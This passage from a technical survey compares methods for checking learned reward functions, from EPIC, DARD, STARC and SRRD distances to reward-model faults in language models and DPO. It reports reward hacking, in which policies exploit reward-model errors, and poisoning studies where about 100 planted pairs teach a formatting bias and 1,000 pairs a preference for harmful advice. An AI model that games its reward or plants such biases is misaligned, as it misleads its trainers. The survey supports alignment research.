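EPIC then calculates the Pearson correlation ρ between the two canonical rewards over a sample of transitions, and converts it to a distance:

distance = √( (1 − ρ) / 2 )

A correlation of 1 gives a distance of 0, a correlation of 0.5 gives 0.5, a correlation of 0 gives 0.71, and a correlation of −1 gives 1. Multiplying a reward by a positive constant, such as 10, doesn't change the correlation, so the distance stays the same.

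Gleave and colleagues proved that a small distance limits regret, the true return lost by following the policy that is best under the learned reward. With D for the EPIC distance and ‖R‖ for the overall size of the true reward, the regret is at most

16 · K · ‖R‖ · D / (1 − γ)

This version of the proof assumes finitely many states and actions. K has the same meaning as before, so the sampled transitions must include every transition the two best policies make.

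The bound can be very loose. In a grid with 100 cells and four actions, sampling all conceivable transitions equally can make K as large as 40,000. If every reward is +1 or −1 and γ is 0.99, the bound on regret is then 64 million times the distance. Regret in that grid can never exceed 200, so the bound is uninformative unless the distance is below about 0.000003. Sampling only transitions that the agent can make gives a smaller K and a tighter bound.

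### A mirage behind the wall

The distance is more useful in practice than the bound suggests, but it depends on which transitions the experimenter samples. Gleave and colleagues tested this in a maze where an agent must go around a wall to reach a goal. They sampled transitions from random behaviour, an expert and a mixture of the two, then trained new agents on each reward with nine seeds. An agent trained on the true reward earned −5.2.

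| Reward | Distance, random data | Distance, expert data | Distance, mixed data | True return of new agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted to true reward values | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 |
| Learned from preferences | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 |
| Learned from demonstrations, using states | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 |
| Learned from demonstrations, using states and actions | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 |
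| "Mirage" | 0.017 | 0.00005 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

EPIC ranked the four learned rewards in the same order whichever data it used to compute the distances, and agents trained on the rewards with large distances earned poor returns. Both results also held in a second maze with the wall in a different place. The agents trained alongside the two rewards learned from demonstrations performed well, earning −5.4 and −5.1, but new agents trained on those rewards failed. EPIC revealed this gap without training any agents. However, the four rewards fall into two widely separated groups, so this is little evidence that EPIC can rank rewards of similar quality.

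The researchers designed the last reward to defeat the method. It matches the true reward everywhere except near one spot on the far side of the wall, where it is higher than at the goal. Random behaviour seldom reaches that spot and the expert almost never does, so both distances are tiny. The mixture reveals the problem because it gets around the wall like the expert and then wanders.

Gleave and colleagues recommend sampling plausible transitions as broadly as possible. They point out that every black-box test, including training a policy, is informative only about the transitions it visits. But the new agents in the table found the mirage without being directed to it, which a fixed sample cannot do.

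### Leaving out impossible moves

EPIC's canonical form pairs states at random, so many of its transitions cannot happen. One might move a household robot from the kitchen to the bedroom in a single step, and a learned reward's value for that jump is arbitrary. Gleave and colleagues included impossible transitions deliberately, since they might become possible in another environment. In *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022) argue that including them makes EPIC's distance unreliable for learned rewards.

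Their distance, DARD, uses a model of the environment to pick the next states. Its canonical form is

R(s, a, s′) + average of [ γ · R(s′, A, S″) − R(s, A, S′) − γ · R(S′, A, S″) ]

where S′ is a state that the agent can reach from s in one step, and S″ is one that it can reach from s′. The last term can still pair states that no single action connects, but they are at least close together.

The table shows results for Reacher, averaged over five seeds, with distances from random behaviour. Agents trained on the true reward earned 82.4.

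| Reward | EPIC | DARD | True return of new agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on possible moves, noise on impossible ones | 0.529 | 0 | 83.4 |
| Fitted to shaped true reward values | 0.182 | 0.050 | 82.3 |
| Learned from preferences | 0.165 | 0.064 | 32.8 |

EPIC rates the preference reward as closest to the true reward, although agents trained on it performed by far the worst. DARD ranks the rewards correctly, but the increase from 0.050 to 0.064 is small compared with the drop in performance. In Wulfe and colleagues' other task, avoiding bouncing balls, the preference reward had a larger DARD distance, 0.110, yet agents trained on it did better than those trained on the unshaped true reward. So no single DARD cut-off separates good rewards from bad ones across tasks.

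DARD also assumes that the environment will work the same way when the agent is deployed. It does poorly when neighbouring moves earn almost the same reward, because noise in the learned reward can hide the small real differences between them. This happens, for example, when a robot takes very short steps and its reward is minus its distance to a target.

### Bounds in both directions

A reward can have a large EPIC distance and still be good. Suppose an action leads to one of two places with equal chance. One reward gives 0 for the first place and 10 for the second, while another gives 5 for both. The action is worth 5 on average under either reward, so each policy has the same expected return under both, but EPIC can still assign them a nonzero distance.

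Skalse and colleagues proposed a family of distances, called STARC, that removes this difference as well as shaping. One version replaces R with

c(s, a) = average over next states S′ of [ R(s, a, S′) + γ · V(S′) ] − V(s)

where V is the expected return of some fixed policy, such as acting at random. This is an advantage function, like the one Knox and colleagues found that preferences may teach, but it measures each action against the fixed policy instead of the best one. The method then rescales each result to a standard size and measures how far apart the two are.

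They proved two bounds. Take any switch from one policy to another that the learned reward rates as no worse. The true return lost in the switch is at most

U · (best true return − worst true return) · distance

and for at least one such switch, the loss is at least the same expression with a smaller positive constant L in place of U. The distance is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies in the same order. A small distance is therefore both necessary and sufficient for a small worst-case loss, and any other distance with both properties can differ from STARC only within constant factors.

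EPIC has no such lower bound. Its upper bound also compares the loss with the size of individual rewards, which Skalse and colleagues consider the wrong comparison. If the best and worst policies differ by only 1 point, losing 0.9 is close to total failure, however large the individual rewards are. For DARD, neither kind of bound is known in general. Skalse and colleagues give an environment in which the DARD distance between two rewards is positive even though both rank all policies the same way.

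These proofs also assume finitely many states and actions. U and L depend on the environment and can be far apart. The lower bound guarantees that some bad switch exists, but training may not find it. In tests on small random environments, the correlation with regret was 0.78 for both EPIC and DARD and 0.86 for the STARC version above, which is a worthwhile improvement but still far from perfect prediction.

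Estimation is harder in a continuous task. In Reacher, Skalse and colleagues compared the true reward with a shaped copy of itself. The distance should have been 0 on a scale from 0 to 2, but their estimate was 0.90, apparently because sampling noise can only increase it. The estimated distance was 1.26 for a reward with a second, less valuable target, 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the reversed reward. These estimates rank the rewards correctly, but their error is too large to use them to certify that a reward is safe to optimise.

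### When the data cover few transitions

Even transitions that the agent could make may be missing from the data. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, point out that a 10 × 10 grid has at least 10,000 conceivable transitions, but an agent that moves one cell at a time can make fewer than 400. EPIC's usual estimate divides by the number of transitions there would be if none were missing, so gaps in the data distort the averages and leave some shaping in the canonical reward. In a small example, the canonical reward should always have been 0, but its standard deviation was 2.8 with a third of the transitions missing and 7.4 with 77% missing.

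Their distance, SRRD, uses the canonical form

R(s, a, s′) + average of [ γ · R(s′, A, S₁) − R(s, A, S₂) − γ · R(S₃, A, S₄) + γ² · R(S₁, A, S₅) − γ · R(S₂, A, S₆) + γ · R(S₃, A, S₆) − γ² · R(S₄, A, S₅) ]

Here S₁ and S₂ are states that follow s′ and s, S₃ covers all the starting states in the data, and S₄, S₅ and S₆ are states that follow S₃, S₁ and S₂, respectively. The first three averages combine DARD's nearby moves with EPIC's use of the whole dataset. The last four cancel the shaping this would leave behind. Only the last two need transitions that the data are likely to lack.

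Nyanhongo and colleagues proved upper bounds on the relative error from the shaping that remains. If M is the largest potential and Z the largest unshaped reward, the bounds are M/(3Z) for SRRD, 2M/(3Z) for DARD and M/Z for EPIC. The proof assumes that the data include almost all of the ordinary forward moves. The error measure divides by the number of terms in each method's formula, which favours SRRD because its formula has eight terms and the others have four.

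The experiments are better evidence. When an agent could move only to neighbouring cells, SRRD came much closer than the other distances to scoring a reward and its shaped copy as equivalent, while EPIC did little better than a plain correlation. In another test, a program used the distances to identify which agent a reward came from. It was significantly more accurate with SRRD than with EPIC in 22 of 28 settings, and than with DARD in 24. That is useful for grouping rewards, but it does not show how well a new agent trained on one would do.

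SRRD and DARD take longer to calculate than EPIC. With 1,000 transitions to compare and 1,000 samples for the averages, EPIC takes on the order of a million steps, while SRRD and DARD take on the order of a billion. Nyanhongo and colleagues object that STARC needs a value function, which takes repeated calculation. But STARC needs the value function of only one fixed policy, and calculating that is usually much easier than finding the best policy.

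### Constant rewards

The distances in EPIC, DARD and SRRD are undefined for a constant reward c. All three methods canonicalize it to zero for every transition. EPIC's canonical form is c + γc − c − γc, and the extra terms in SRRD cancel in the same way. The distance uses a correlation, which divides by the standard deviation of each canonicalized reward, and here that is zero. Anyone using these methods has to choose a convention for this case or report it separately.

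STARC's definition covers this case by leaving a zero reward at zero instead of rescaling it. In the version with distances from 0 to 2, a constant reward is at distance 1 from any true reward that distinguishes between policies. A reward unrelated to the true one is at about 1.41, so the constant reward counts as better.

All four methods ignore scale, so nearly constant rewards need care. A learned reward that varies by only a thousandth of a point still has a distance of 0 if it varies in exactly the right way. If that variation is noise, its EPIC distance is about 0.71. The spread of the canonical reward before rescaling shows whether there is much variation to compare.

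### When people are the only reference

When a reward is learned from human preferences, there is usually no true reward to compare it with. Gleave and colleagues suggest training a stand-in reward on a large set of human data and comparing rewards that cost less to produce with that. EPIC distances obey the triangle inequality, so if a learned reward is 0.10 from the stand-in, and the stand-in is within 0.05 of the true reward, the learned reward is at most 0.15 from the true reward. But nobody can measure the 0.05 without the true reward.

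They also suggest grouping rewards learned by different methods or from different data, reasoning that a large group is more likely to be right. This is reasonable if the methods make independent mistakes. But Eisenstein and colleagues' reward models shared errors across seeds, and models built on Llama shared a preference from pretraining, so a large group can also be wrong. Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, accept that EPIC may help with grouping but that it cannot show whether any reward is correct.

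Comparing runs that differ only in their seeds is a safer use. It requires no true reward because it only checks whether the runs agree.

### Looking at what the reward responds to

Inspection relies on a person's judgement instead of a reference reward. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* used two kinds of saliency map to show which parts of an image most affect the learned reward. A gradient map shows how sensitive the reward is to a small change in each pixel. An occlusion map is made by blurring one region at a time and recording the change in reward.

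In one gridworld, the agent should earn 1 for covering a goal block and 0 otherwise. The reward network received an image from before each move and one from after it. The gradient map showed that the network relied almost entirely on the second image, although a goal covered by the move is visible only in the first. The researchers guessed that the network had learned to output 0 whenever a goal was visible and 1 when none was.

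They tested images made by hand and confirmed the flaw that the map had suggested. The output was close to 1 with the goal block removed, close to 0 with two goals and the agent on one of them, and negative with many goals.

However, agents trained on this reward in a world with two goals did almost as well as agents trained on the true one. Saliency methods give equal weight to every change in output, including changes of scale that don't affect the best policy. But swapping the values of the two best states can completely change the policy even if the output changes only slightly.

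The Atari game Seaquest gave a similar result. The reward network relied mainly on the score display, which changes when the player earns a point. Removing the display made the network's output much noisier, but it improved the agents trained on the learned reward. They earned 58% as much as agents trained on the true reward, compared with 41% when the display was visible. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* recommends removing score displays from such tests, because a network can get the reward from the display without learning anything about the game.

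### Simplifying the reward first

Harmless shaping can make a reward hard to read. Jenner and Gleave therefore search for a potential Φ that makes the shaped reward as simple as possible, then plot the result. One version minimises the average size of the rewards, so that most of them are near zero, and another minimises the change in reward from one step to the next.

The method works well on hand-made rewards. In a 10 × 10 grid where random shaping obscured the reward, it recovered something close to the original reward of 1 at the goal. Rewards learned from preferences in the same grid stayed noisy, although the goal became a little easier to see. In Mountain Car, where an underpowered car has to get up a hill, the learned rewards became clearer but some noise remained.

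On shaped copies of the true reward in Mountain Car, the method recovered a clean result, so the noise that remains in the learned rewards after simplification probably reflects real errors and not shaping. Those errors would not necessarily spoil a policy. The evidence also consists of plots that the researchers judged by eye. And an agent may learn different behaviour from the original and the simplified reward, because shaping can make the best policy easier or harder to find.

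### Two paths and their rewards

An explanation can also contrast two pieces of behaviour. In *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories*, Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2024) take part of an agent's path, generate an alternative from the same starting state, and show both with their average rewards. If a car gets +4 for driving straight and +2 for swerving, a user might guess that the reward penalises swerving. The program searches for pairs that are short, similar and realistic but have very different rewards. It also favours starting points where the choice of action matters and pairs unlike those it has already shown.

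They tested the method on a single reward, learned from demonstrations in a gridworld where an agent rescues people from a burning building. They evaluated the explanations with a neural network instead of human judges. The network learned from 800 explanations, using 46 handmade features of each path, and then predicted the rewards of new paths. Its predictions had a correlation of at most 0.60 with the actual rewards, so they accounted for at most about 36% of the variation.

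The network learned significantly more from explanations found by the most thorough search than from those found by a quicker one, and much less from random pairs. The thorough search took about 15 seconds per explanation, or more than three hours for 800. Wehner and colleagues acknowledge that the results may not hold for people, who can follow only a few features at once and are unlikely to study hundreds of examples. The test measured whether the network could predict the reward, which is easier than noticing that the reward is wrong.

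### What each check offers

| Check | Catches | Misses | Needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out accuracy | Poor predictions on behaviour like the test data | Errors in behaviour that the test data rarely show | Some spare comparisons |
| EPIC | Differences that shaping and scale cannot explain, even if they matter only in a new environment | Errors outside the sampled states; gives false alarms over impossible moves | True reward |
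| DARD | Differences on moves that are possible or nearly so | Problems that appear when the environment changes; small differences between neighbouring moves | True reward and a model of the environment |
| STARC | Any difference in how two rewards rank policies, if calculated exactly | Small differences in large tasks, where estimates are noisy | True reward and the value of one fixed policy |
| SRRD | Differences that remain visible when data are sparse | Errors on moves absent from the data | True reward and more computing than EPIC |
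| Comparing learned rewards with each other | Disagreement between seeds, methods or datasets | Errors that all the rewards share | Several trained reward models |
| Saliency maps | Reliance on unexpected inputs | Whether that reliance affects the policy | Little computing, and a person to interpret the maps |
| Hand-made inputs | A particular suspected flaw | Flaws that nobody thought to test | A person's time for every test |
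| Simplification | Structure hidden by shaping | Whether the remaining noise matters | A search for one potential function |
| Counterfactual trajectories | Changes in behaviour that raise or lower the reward | Most of the variation in reward, in the one test so far | Up to 15 seconds per explanation, and a reader |

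## What makes reward models for language flat, unstable or sensitive to wording?

Language model researchers have no true reward to compare reward models against, so they have also looked for specific faults in how these models learn and tried to fix them one at a time.

### The same scores for every question

Training a reward model on rankings can make it spread its scores the same way for different kinds of prompt, a fault called reward collapse. One would expect scores near the two ends of the scale for a question with a right answer, and more evenly spread scores for a request for a poem, which can have many good answers of gradually differing quality.

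Suppose a labeller ranks four answers to each prompt, and the reward model gives them scores r₁ to r₄ between 0 and 1, with r₁ for the best. Training on every pair in the ranking minimises

loss = − Σ U(rᵢ − rⱼ)

over all pairs in which answer i ranks above answer j. With U = log σ, this is the Bradley-Terry loss. The prompt appears nowhere in the formula. If the network is flexible enough to fit each prompt separately, the same four scores are therefore best for every prompt.

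When four ranked answers are scored from 0 to 1, the Bradley-Terry loss is lowest at scores of 1, 1, 0 and 0, where it totals 2.64. Evenly spaced scores have a loss of 2.76. The model therefore gives the best and second-best answers the same score, whether they are poems or answers to a sum.

A different U produces a different spread. With U(d) = −1/d, which heavily penalises near-ties, the best scores are 1, 0.68, 0.32 and 0. The remedy is to let U depend on the prompt, for example log σ for questions with right and wrong answers and −1/d for open-ended ones. In experiments, prompt-dependent losses greatly reduced the collapse. But someone has to decide which prompts are open-ended, and the spread of scores then reflects that decision rather than anything the labellers reported. Labels that record how much better one answer is, such as the seven-grade labels described earlier, would supply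 some of the missing information.

The argument assumes bounded scores, the same pattern of comparisons for every prompt, and training that continues until the network fits nearly every ranking. If training stops early or uses contradictory labels, the spread of scores can differ between prompts. On new prompts, the spread also depends on how the network generalises.

### Correct rankings and slow learning

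Another problem is that a policy trained on scores of 1, 1, 0 and 0 would soon write mostly answers from the top half. Those answers all score 1, so the reward would no longer show which of them is better.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, measure this kind of flatness by the reward variance, the average squared distance between an answer's reward and the policy's mean reward for that prompt. The average weights each answer by its probability under the policy, so answers the policy almost never writes hardly count. Accuracy, by contrast, depends only on the order of the answers, not on the size of the gaps between their rewards.

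They proved that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

V^(−1/3)

where V is the reward variance at the start of training, averaged over the training prompts. Dividing V by 1,000 makes this minimum time ten times as long. The result applies to gains in the true reward as well as the learned one. Low variance makes the gradient, the signal that changes the policy, small. The proof shows that it also stops the gradient from growing quickly later.

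Suppose a policy writes answers A and B about half the time each, and gibberish, C, once in a million answers:

| Answer | True reward | Reward model 1 | Reward model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 0.98 | −1 |
| C | −1 | −1 | 0 |

Model 1 ranks all three pairs correctly. Model 2 places gibberish above B, so its accuracy is 67%. If the policy has a separate adjustable weight for each answer, training raises A's weight at the rate

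π(A) · (r(A) − average reward)

which is 0.5 · 0.01 = 0.005 with model 1 and 0.5 · 1 = 0.5 with model 2. The less accurate model therefore teaches the policy to prefer A 100 times as fast. Both models already use the whole range from −1 to 1, but model 1 spends nearly all of it on an answer that the policy never writes.

Razin and colleagues tested the idea on Pythia, a language model with 2.8 billion parameters. They used a public reward model, ArmoRM, as the ground truth, and compressed the gaps between its scores to make a reward model with perfect accuracy and low variance. After they rescaled all the rewards to comparable units, the compressed model had a variance of 0.11. Five ordinary reward models had variances of 0.31 to 0.63, but ranked only 59 to 66% of pairs of the policy's own answers correctly. Training on the perfectly accurate model raised the true reward much more slowly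 than training on the less accurate ones. For the first couple of passes through the prompts, a learned reward worked better than the ground truth, which had a variance of 0.26. With longer training, gains from the learned rewards levelled off sooner and could reverse.

Across the six reward models, variance correlated at 0.83 with the gain in true reward after one pass. Accuracy on the policy's own answers correlated at −0.28, and the average of variance and overall accuracy at 0.94. The negative correlation doesn't mean accuracy is usually harmful, because there were only six models and the researchers designed one to be accurate but flat. More accurate models also let the policy reach a given true reward with less drift from its starting point.

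Flatness is a problem for gradual training only, since best-of-n selection needs just the correct order.

### Scores that grow with the hidden state

Large gaps bring their own risk, since the Bradley-Terry loss keeps rewarding wider ones. Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, looked at where the growth happens inside the network. A reward model summarises a prompt and answer in a list of numbers h, called the hidden state, and multiplies it by a list of weights w. The score is therefore

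r = ‖w‖ · ‖h‖ · cos ψ

where ‖w‖ and ‖h‖ are the lengths, or norms, of the two lists and ψ is the angle between them. In their models, ‖w‖ stayed near 1. The distance between the hidden states of preferred and rejected answers grew instead, and it grew much more for some pairs than for others.

This could make scores unreliable on new text. If cos ψ is 0.1, a hidden state with a norm of 20 has a score of 2, and one with a norm of 60 has a score of 6. An unfamiliar style that increased the norm from 20 to 60 would triple the score without changing the hidden state's direction.

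Their remedy adds a penalty to the loss for each batch of training pairs:

λ · (average of all scores in the batch)²

Hong and colleagues write that this pushes back on each answer in proportion to its own score. That does not follow from the formula. Its slope is the same for every answer in the batch and depends only on the batch average, so a pair with scores of 100 and −100 costs nothing. Over many random batches of B pairs, the penalty instead averages

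λ · (μ² + v/B)

where μ is the overall mean score and v is the variance of the pairs' midpoints. It therefore gently pulls the midpoints of different prompts together, a weaker version of the penalty that Eisenstein and colleagues used to centre each pair on zero. This may reduce the norms, because a pair with scores of 50 and 48 needs large hidden states to express a small gap. The norms did vary less with the penalty, even if the stated reason is wrong.

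To test the penalty, the researchers trained on 51,200 comparisons of answers from 17 language models. They varied whether the test prompts were new and whether the answers came from four other language models. The penalty gave the best agreement with the ground truth in all four combinations. Capping the useful gap between two scores sometimes helped with answers from new models. Dividing each gap by the size of its scores did worse in all four combinations, which suggests that the norm contains useful information.

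A model trained with a loss that pushed the scores of preferred answers above zero and those of rejected answers below it also did worse than the plain model. Hong and colleagues see this as support for their account, since that loss widens the gaps between scores. But the loss also pushes a good answer's score below zero whenever it loses to a better one, which alone could explain the worse performance.

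The next test used a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and RM-Bench, a set of comparisons that separates substance from style. The better answer has the plainer style in the hard pairs and the more elaborate style in the easy pairs.

| Penalty strength λ | Hard | Normal | Easy | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.8% | 74.0% | 88.4% | 70.1% |
| 0.0001 | 47.9% | 74.3% | 87.4% | 69.9% |
| 0.001 | 52.1% | 73.5% | 85.0% | 70.2% |
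| 0.01 | 55.7% | 72.5% | 81.9% | 70.0% |

Overall accuracy hardly changed, but the model with the penalty did better on hard pairs and worse on easy ones, as one would expect if it relied less on style. That change may be worthwhile, because the benchmark's developers found that accuracy on hard pairs was the best predictor of how well a trained policy would do, while accuracy on easy pairs had almost no predictive value. However, the model without the penalty was a published one, so other differences in training may have contributed to the results.

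A policy trained with the penalised reward (λ = 0.001) wrote answers 39% shorter than one trained with the published model. Its win rate on AlpacaEval, where a language model judges answers to 805 prompts, was 9.0% compared with 8.4%, which Hong and colleagues describe as a 7% increase in relative terms. The difference of 0.6 points is smaller than the sampling error of about one point for a test of that size, so the shorter answers are the clearer result.

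### A hundred pairs that teach a format

A reward model can learn to favor a style from a tiny part of its data. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) found that 39% of the answers preferred by users of a public chatbot comparison site contained lists, compared with 32% of rejected answers. This doesn't prove that people like lists, since better chatbots may use more of them. The researchers therefore made pairs of answers that were identical except for one format. GPT-4 Turbo, a language model often used as a judge, chose the version with bold text 90% of the time and the one with emojis 87% of the time. A public Bradley-Terry reward model chose bold text 96% of the time but emojis only 15% of the time.

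They then removed formatted answers from a set of 71,600 comparisons and added a few pairs in which the formatted version always won. The table shows how often the resulting reward models preferred the formatted version in 200 test pairs.

| Planted pairs | Prefers bold text | Prefers lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| About 100 (0.14%) | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| About 250 (0.35%) | 66.0% | 74.0% |
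| About 500 (0.70%) | 88.0% | 77.5% |

So few pairs probably have such a large effect because the two answers in each pair differ only in format. In an ordinary pair, the label could reflect accuracy, tone, length or many other features, but here only the format can explain it. The rest of the data contained no formatted answers to contradict the pattern, so the same number of planted pairs might have less effect in an ordinary dataset.

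Policies then amplified the preference for formatting, because adding a list is easier than improving an answer. The effect was stronger when the reward model kept scoring the policy's latest answers than when it scored one batch at the start. Even a reward model trained without formatted answers made a policy use more bold text and lists.

Zhang and colleagues' remedy gives the reward model two outputs, one for quality and one for format. Their sum has to predict the preferences, and an extra loss for each batch is

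|corr(quality score, format count)| − corr(format score, format count)

where the format count is, for example, the number of bold words. This pushes the influence of format into the format score, which the developer can then discard. The difficulty is that bold text appears in fewer than 2% of answers in many datasets, so most batches contain almost none and the correlations are unstable. The researchers solved this by grouping the pairs that contain the format and skipping the extra loss in batches without any.

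The last four columns show accuracy on parts of RewardBench, after the researchers removed pairs in which format could have influenced the label.

| Training | Prefers bold | Prefers lists | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.0% | 92.5% | 98.3% | 71.4% | 83.1% | 85.1% |
| Deleting pairs with bold text or lists | 49.0% | 52.5% | 92.2% | 64.4% | 75.5% | 81.4% |
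| Two outputs for bold text, no grouping | 56.0% | not reported | 84.2% | 63.3% | 75.8% | 81.0% |
| Two outputs for bold text, grouped | 54.5% | not reported | 98.0% | 72.5% | 83.3% | 88.6% |
| Two outputs for both formats, grouped | 50.5% | 53.0% | 97.2% | 72.8% | 82.9% | 89.7% |

Deleting the formatted pairs removed the bias, but it also removed 57% of the data. The two-output method with grouping removed most of the bias and lost almost no accuracy. The two-output method works only for formats that someone has thought of and can count. It also treats every effect of a list as bias, even though a list makes a recipe easier to follow.

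A small dataset can also distort how reward models judge content. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (October 2026) describes reward models trained on 1,000 pairs in which plausible but harmful advice was preferred to sound advice of similar length. Their preference for harm carried over to general, open-ended questions. Training on a harmless preference for politer answers had no such effect. Language models trained on the same pairs shifted much less, but the comparison is imperfect because it uses probabilities for the language models and scores for the reward models.

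### Rewording the same answer

A more general test changes the wording and checks whether the reward model's preference stays the same. *reWordBench* (2025) edits RewardBench in ways that should preserve the meaning, or at least the ranking. Some edits paraphrase the text, and others target features of code, mathematics or safety prompts. All the top reward models on the original benchmark were brittle under these edits. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025), which reuses the test, describes large drops in accuracy even after minor edits. A high benchmark score can therefore depend partly on the exact wording of the test.

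To reduce sensitivity to wording, *reWordBench* penalizes a reward model when its scores differ between paraphrases. This made the scores more stable, and policies trained on them gave better answers. However, language models wrote some of the paraphrases and judged the final answers, so the paraphrases may not all preserve the original meaning and the answers may not really be better.

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, try to remove misleading features without naming them in advance. Their method, CausalRM, splits the hidden state into two parts, which they call causal and non-causal. The reward depends only on the causal part, and a penalty limits how much information that part can hold. A second network tries to predict the preferences from the non-causal part, and training adjusts that part to prevent this.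 The two parts together must also reconstruct the original hidden state, so that information isn't lost in the split.

In tests on mathematics and dialogue, CausalRM improved the reward models and the policies, and made the rewards less sensitive to length and flattery. But its loss cannot identify causes. Suppose longer answers win 60% of the training comparisons only because labellers were careless. Length then helps to predict the labels, so training pushes it out of the non-causal part and favours keeping it in the causal part. The limit on information may remove length if it is a weak predictor, but not if it is a strong one. Other evidence is needed to distinguish a strong misleading feature from a real cause, such as the reasons that Hwang and colleagues collected with their robot preferences.

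### Which training choices changed the results most?

The source of the compared answers made a large difference in Razin and colleagues' experiments. Their five ordinary reward models differed only in how many training prompts had answers from the policy, while the rest had answers from the UltraFeedback dataset, written by various other language models.

| Prompts with the policy's own answers | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
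|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.63 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.62 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.56 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.44 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.31 | 58.7% | 76.2% |

A developer who measured accuracy only on UltraFeedback would choose the last model, but reward models that did well there and poorly on the policy's own answers were bad for training policies, which tended to exploit them. Compared with using the policy's answers for every prompt, using them for 75% of prompts kept nearly all the variance, lowered accuracy on those answers by less than half a point, and raised accuracy on UltraFeedback answers by ten points.

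Variety among the models that write the answers matters too. Hong and colleagues' plain reward model agreed with the ground truth on about 85% of pairs when only the prompts were new, but on about 79% when the answers also came from unfamiliar models.

As described earlier, the choice of base model can change a reward model's benchmark score more than the seed does. But a higher score doesn't guarantee a better policy. Razin and colleagues trained several Pythia and Llama policies on four public reward models with RewardBench scores from 65.4 to 90.9. The reward model that produced the largest gain in true reward differed from policy to policy. The lowest-scoring one had the highest reward variance for every policy and produced the largest rise in learned reward, but because of its errors it didn't produce the largest gain in true reward. A developer therefore needs to test a reward model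 on answers from the policy it will train.

Averages can also hide a reward model's failures on particular prompts. In *When RLHF Fails*, Abahana (2026) followed individual prompts through the training of small GPT-2 models, with Claude judging the answers. In the most aggressive run, which had no KL penalty, the learned reward rose while the judge's score fell in 37 of 256 comparisons between successive checkpoints, and Abahana counts these as reward hacking. Both scores rose in 26 comparisons, both fell in 27, and the learned reward fell while the judge's score rose in 30. If the two scores had moved independently, about 34 comparisons would have counted as reward hacking. The result is therefore better evidence that the learned reward had little connection with judged quality than that the policy had learned to exploit it. Subtracting a penalty for the reward model's uncertainty reduced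 the share of comparisons counted as reward hacking from 14% to 11%, a difference that could be chance.

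## Do methods without a separate reward model avoid these failures?

Some methods skip the reward model and train a language model directly on the comparisons. This fixes the value of the arbitrary constant that a reward model can add to its scores for each prompt. It also removes the reinforcement learning stage, which searches for answers that the reward model overrates. But the reward gap between two answers can still grow without limit, and misleading patterns in the data still affect the result. Direct training can also fail in a new way, by producing a model that ranks answers almost perfectly but can no longer write a sensible one.

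### A reward inside the policy

The best-known direct method is direct preference optimisation (DPO). Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived it from the usual objective, the reward minus a KL penalty of strength β. For any reward r, the policy that does best on this objective is

π(y|x) = ρ(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where ρ is the starting model and Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities for prompt x add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

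r(x, y) = β · log(π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)) + β · log Z(x)

The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels in a comparison. Putting the rest into the Bradley-Terry loss, with c the chosen answer and d the rejected one, gives

loss = −log σ( β · log(π(c|x)/ρ(c|x)) − β · log(π(d|x)/ρ(d|x)) )

The implicit reward is β · log(π(y|x)/ρ(y|x)). If β is 0.1 and training has doubled the probability of c and halved that of d, their implicit rewards are about 0.07 and −0.07, and the predicted chance that a labeller prefers c is 53%. Training needs only the recorded comparisons, since the policy doesn't have to generate any text.

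The implicit reward has no free constant. Adding 1 to the reward of every answer to a prompt would multiply each answer's probability by exp(1/β), so the probabilities would no longer add up to 1. Rafailov and colleagues proved that, despite this restriction, every Bradley-Terry reward has an implicit reward that makes the same predictions and has the same best policy, provided the policy can represent any set of probabilities.

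### When every label points the same way

If labellers always prefer c to d, a wider gap between the rewards for c and d always lowers DPO's loss, as it does a reward model's. In ordinary RLHF, the reward model's scores are finite when its training stops, and the KL penalty then keeps the policy near its starting model. DPO has no separate second stage. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) describes the learned reward as an important source of regularisation (restraint on overfitting) that direct training loses.

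A larger β slows the drift. The loss is close to zero once the reward gap reaches 5. To reach that gap, the probability of c relative to d must grow by a factor of e⁵⁰ if β is 0.1, but only by e⁵, or about 150, if β is 1. With either β, the loss keeps falling as the probability of d approaches zero, so β doesn't change where training would eventually end.

In *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) worked out what that end point can look like, assuming that each answer appears in only one pair and that the policy has a separate adjustable weight for each answer. A policy then minimises the DPO loss if it gives the rejected answers zero probability and the preferred ones any probability above zero.

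Suppose the starting model gives c and d equal probability. One trained policy gives c 90% and d 0.09%, while another gives c 0.1% and d 0.0001%. Both policies make c 1,000 times as likely as d, so they have the same loss. But the second policy nearly always writes something that no labeller compared.

Fisch and colleagues also studied a toy model that chooses each word independently. Suppose its vocabulary is "the", "cat", "dog" and "sat", and the labeller prefers "the cat sat" to "the dog sat". The two sentences differ in only one word, so DPO raises the weight of "cat" and lowers that of "dog", which pushes all the probability toward "cat". The probability of "the cat sat" rises from 1.6% to 2.2%, then falls. When "the cat sat" is about 400 times as likely as "the dog sat", its probability is 0.2%, while that of "cat cat cat" is 75%.

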